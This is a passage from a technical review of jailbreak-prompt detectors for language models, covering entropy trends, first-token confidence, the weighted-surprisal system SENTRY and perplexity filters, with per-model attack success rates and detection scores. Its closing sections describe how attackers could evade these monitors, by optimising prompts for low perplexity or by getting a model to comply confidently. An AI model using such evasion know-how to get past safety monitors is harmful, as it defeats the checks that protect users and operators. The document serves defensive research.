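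The test looks only for rising entropy, but entropy may not rise in other kinds of harmful prompt. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) computed entropies from a layer about two-thirds of the way through three models. A prompt's average entropy was inconsistent at detecting harmful prompts, with AUROCs of 0.67 on Llama, 0.89 on Qwen3 and 0.62 on Gemma in one comparison. The trend in entropy along the prompt was more consistent, with an AUROC of about 0.8 on all three. But entropy tended to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 and to rise in Gemma, so the researchers had to learn the direction for each model from separate data. Their prompts were harmful requests, not machine-optimised text, so the results don't contradict those for the running sum.

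### Uncertainty in the first words of an answer

A detector can instead use the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports that this confidence differed clearly between adversarial and harmless prompts for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The proposed detector flags prompts that produce low confidence. It widens the gap by adjusting the temperature and adding an instruction to the prompt.

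In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) used the first ten tokens in a system called SENTRY. They expected a safety-trained model to be confident when it answers a harmless question and when it refuses a plainly harmful one, often with a stock phrase. They expected it to be less confident when responding to an adversarial prompt, which leads it into text unlike its training data.

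SENTRY gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. It deletes each token in turn and measures how similar the shortened sentence is to the original. The relevance of token i is

R_i = 1 − |similarity of the sentence with and without token i|

After dividing each relevance by the total to get weights r_i that add up to one, SENTRY computes

score = Σ_i r_i · (−log p(x_i | prompt and earlier answer tokens))

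Suppose three answer tokens have surprisals of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5, and weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The score is 0.94, compared with an unweighted average of 0.57, because the uncertain token is also the most relevant.

Despite the paper's title, SENTRY is a weighted surprisal, not the entropy of the whole distribution. In these experiments the model always chose its most probable token, so each surprisal is −log of the highest probability. SENTRY is therefore closer to the confidence scores used in many of the image experiments than to entropy.

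Rubenbauer and colleagues compared 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful ones and 50 adversarial ones on eight open models. The scores below are averages over the middle half of each group. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal:

| Model | Harmless | Plainly harmful | Adversarial | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
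| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

Adversarial prompts had the highest scores on six models but scored lower than harmless prompts on the other two, Falcon3 and Vicuna. Falcon3 refused every attack, and refusals tend to be confident. Vicuna complied with nearly all of them but was still confident. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute Vicuna's confidence to its weak safety training and say that SENTRY suits only models that already have safety training.

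Rubenbauer and colleagues set the threshold so that 75% of harmless prompts fall below it. This requires no examples of attacks, but it flags about 25% of harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught every successful attack and flagged about 19 of the 100 other prompts, for an F1 of 0.84. Llama Guard scored 0.63, but it had only ten tokens of each answer to judge, and they acknowledge that it needs much more text. Weighting by relevance did better than the unweighted score on five of the seven models in this comparison, the same on Llama 2 and worse on Vicuna.

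On each model, all 50 adversarial prompts used the same disguise around different requests, so they are less varied than their number suggests. On the DeepSeek model, the lower and upper quartiles of the adversarial scores were both 0.81, so about half of the answers may have begun with the same ten tokens. A larger test with 200 prompts of each kind gave similar F1 scores, between 0.77 and 0.82 on the Llama and Mistral models, but it reused the same disguises.

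### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Harmless but unusual prompts clearly overlap with attacks in perplexity, but the evidence for entropy is mixed. In a separate experiment on LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with increasingly high perplexity and reset the threshold each time. When the harmless prompts' perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks, the entropy sum caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts. When they were three times as high, it still caught 84% of attacks and flagged only 18% of harmless prompts, while windowed perplexity flagged 99%. Unusual wording alone therefore doesn't seem to make the entropy sum flag a prompt.

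But Alshaalan and Rodrigues left Swahili and Finnish out of this experiment because the model splits those languages into tokens in extreme ways, and they give no false alarm rates by language or for code. An operator would most need the figures for these cases. With k at zero, even a slight but steady difference from the system prompt adds up. Their illustrations use a threshold of 43.9, which a harmless message whose Z averages 0.2 would reach after about 220 tokens.

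SENTRY's threshold also depends heavily on which harmless prompts the defender collects. On Llama 3 8B, the first 50 prompts gave a threshold of 0.21. Among 2,000 harmless prompts from another collection, the middle half averaged 0.24, so that threshold would probably flag about half of them. These figures cast doubt on Rubenbauer and colleagues' conclusion that 50 prompts generalise fairly well. They acknowledge that the relevance weights may be less reliable in languages with little training data.

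Harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones caused the worst failure. When Nikolenko and colleagues used them as the clean group, the average AUROC of their best trend measure fell from 0.94 to 0.35 on both Llama and Qwen3, which means the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

### Attackers who know the signal

Neither entropy study tested an attacker who was trying to evade its detection method. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used some prompts optimised to read fluently or to get past LLaMA Guard, but none optimised to keep entropy steady, though they name such attacks as a risk. Rubenbauer and colleagues state that they assume attackers won't optimise against SENTRY.

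Tests of perplexity filters give conflicting hints about what would happen. When Jain and colleagues made the attack search also lower perplexity, the prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter. Only about 20% passed the windowed one, and by then the prompts worked no better than the plain harmful request. Jain and colleagues suggested that text is harder to optimise than images because an attacker has to swap whole tokens instead of making tiny adjustments. About six months later, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported adapted attacks with perplexities well below those of natural prompts. The earlier difficulty may have come from the search methods of 2023 rather than a lasting property of text.

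To evade SENTRY, an attacker would need the model to comply confidently. Vicuna already did so even when attackers weren't trying to make it confident, and SENTRY caught only a third of the successful attacks on Vicuna.
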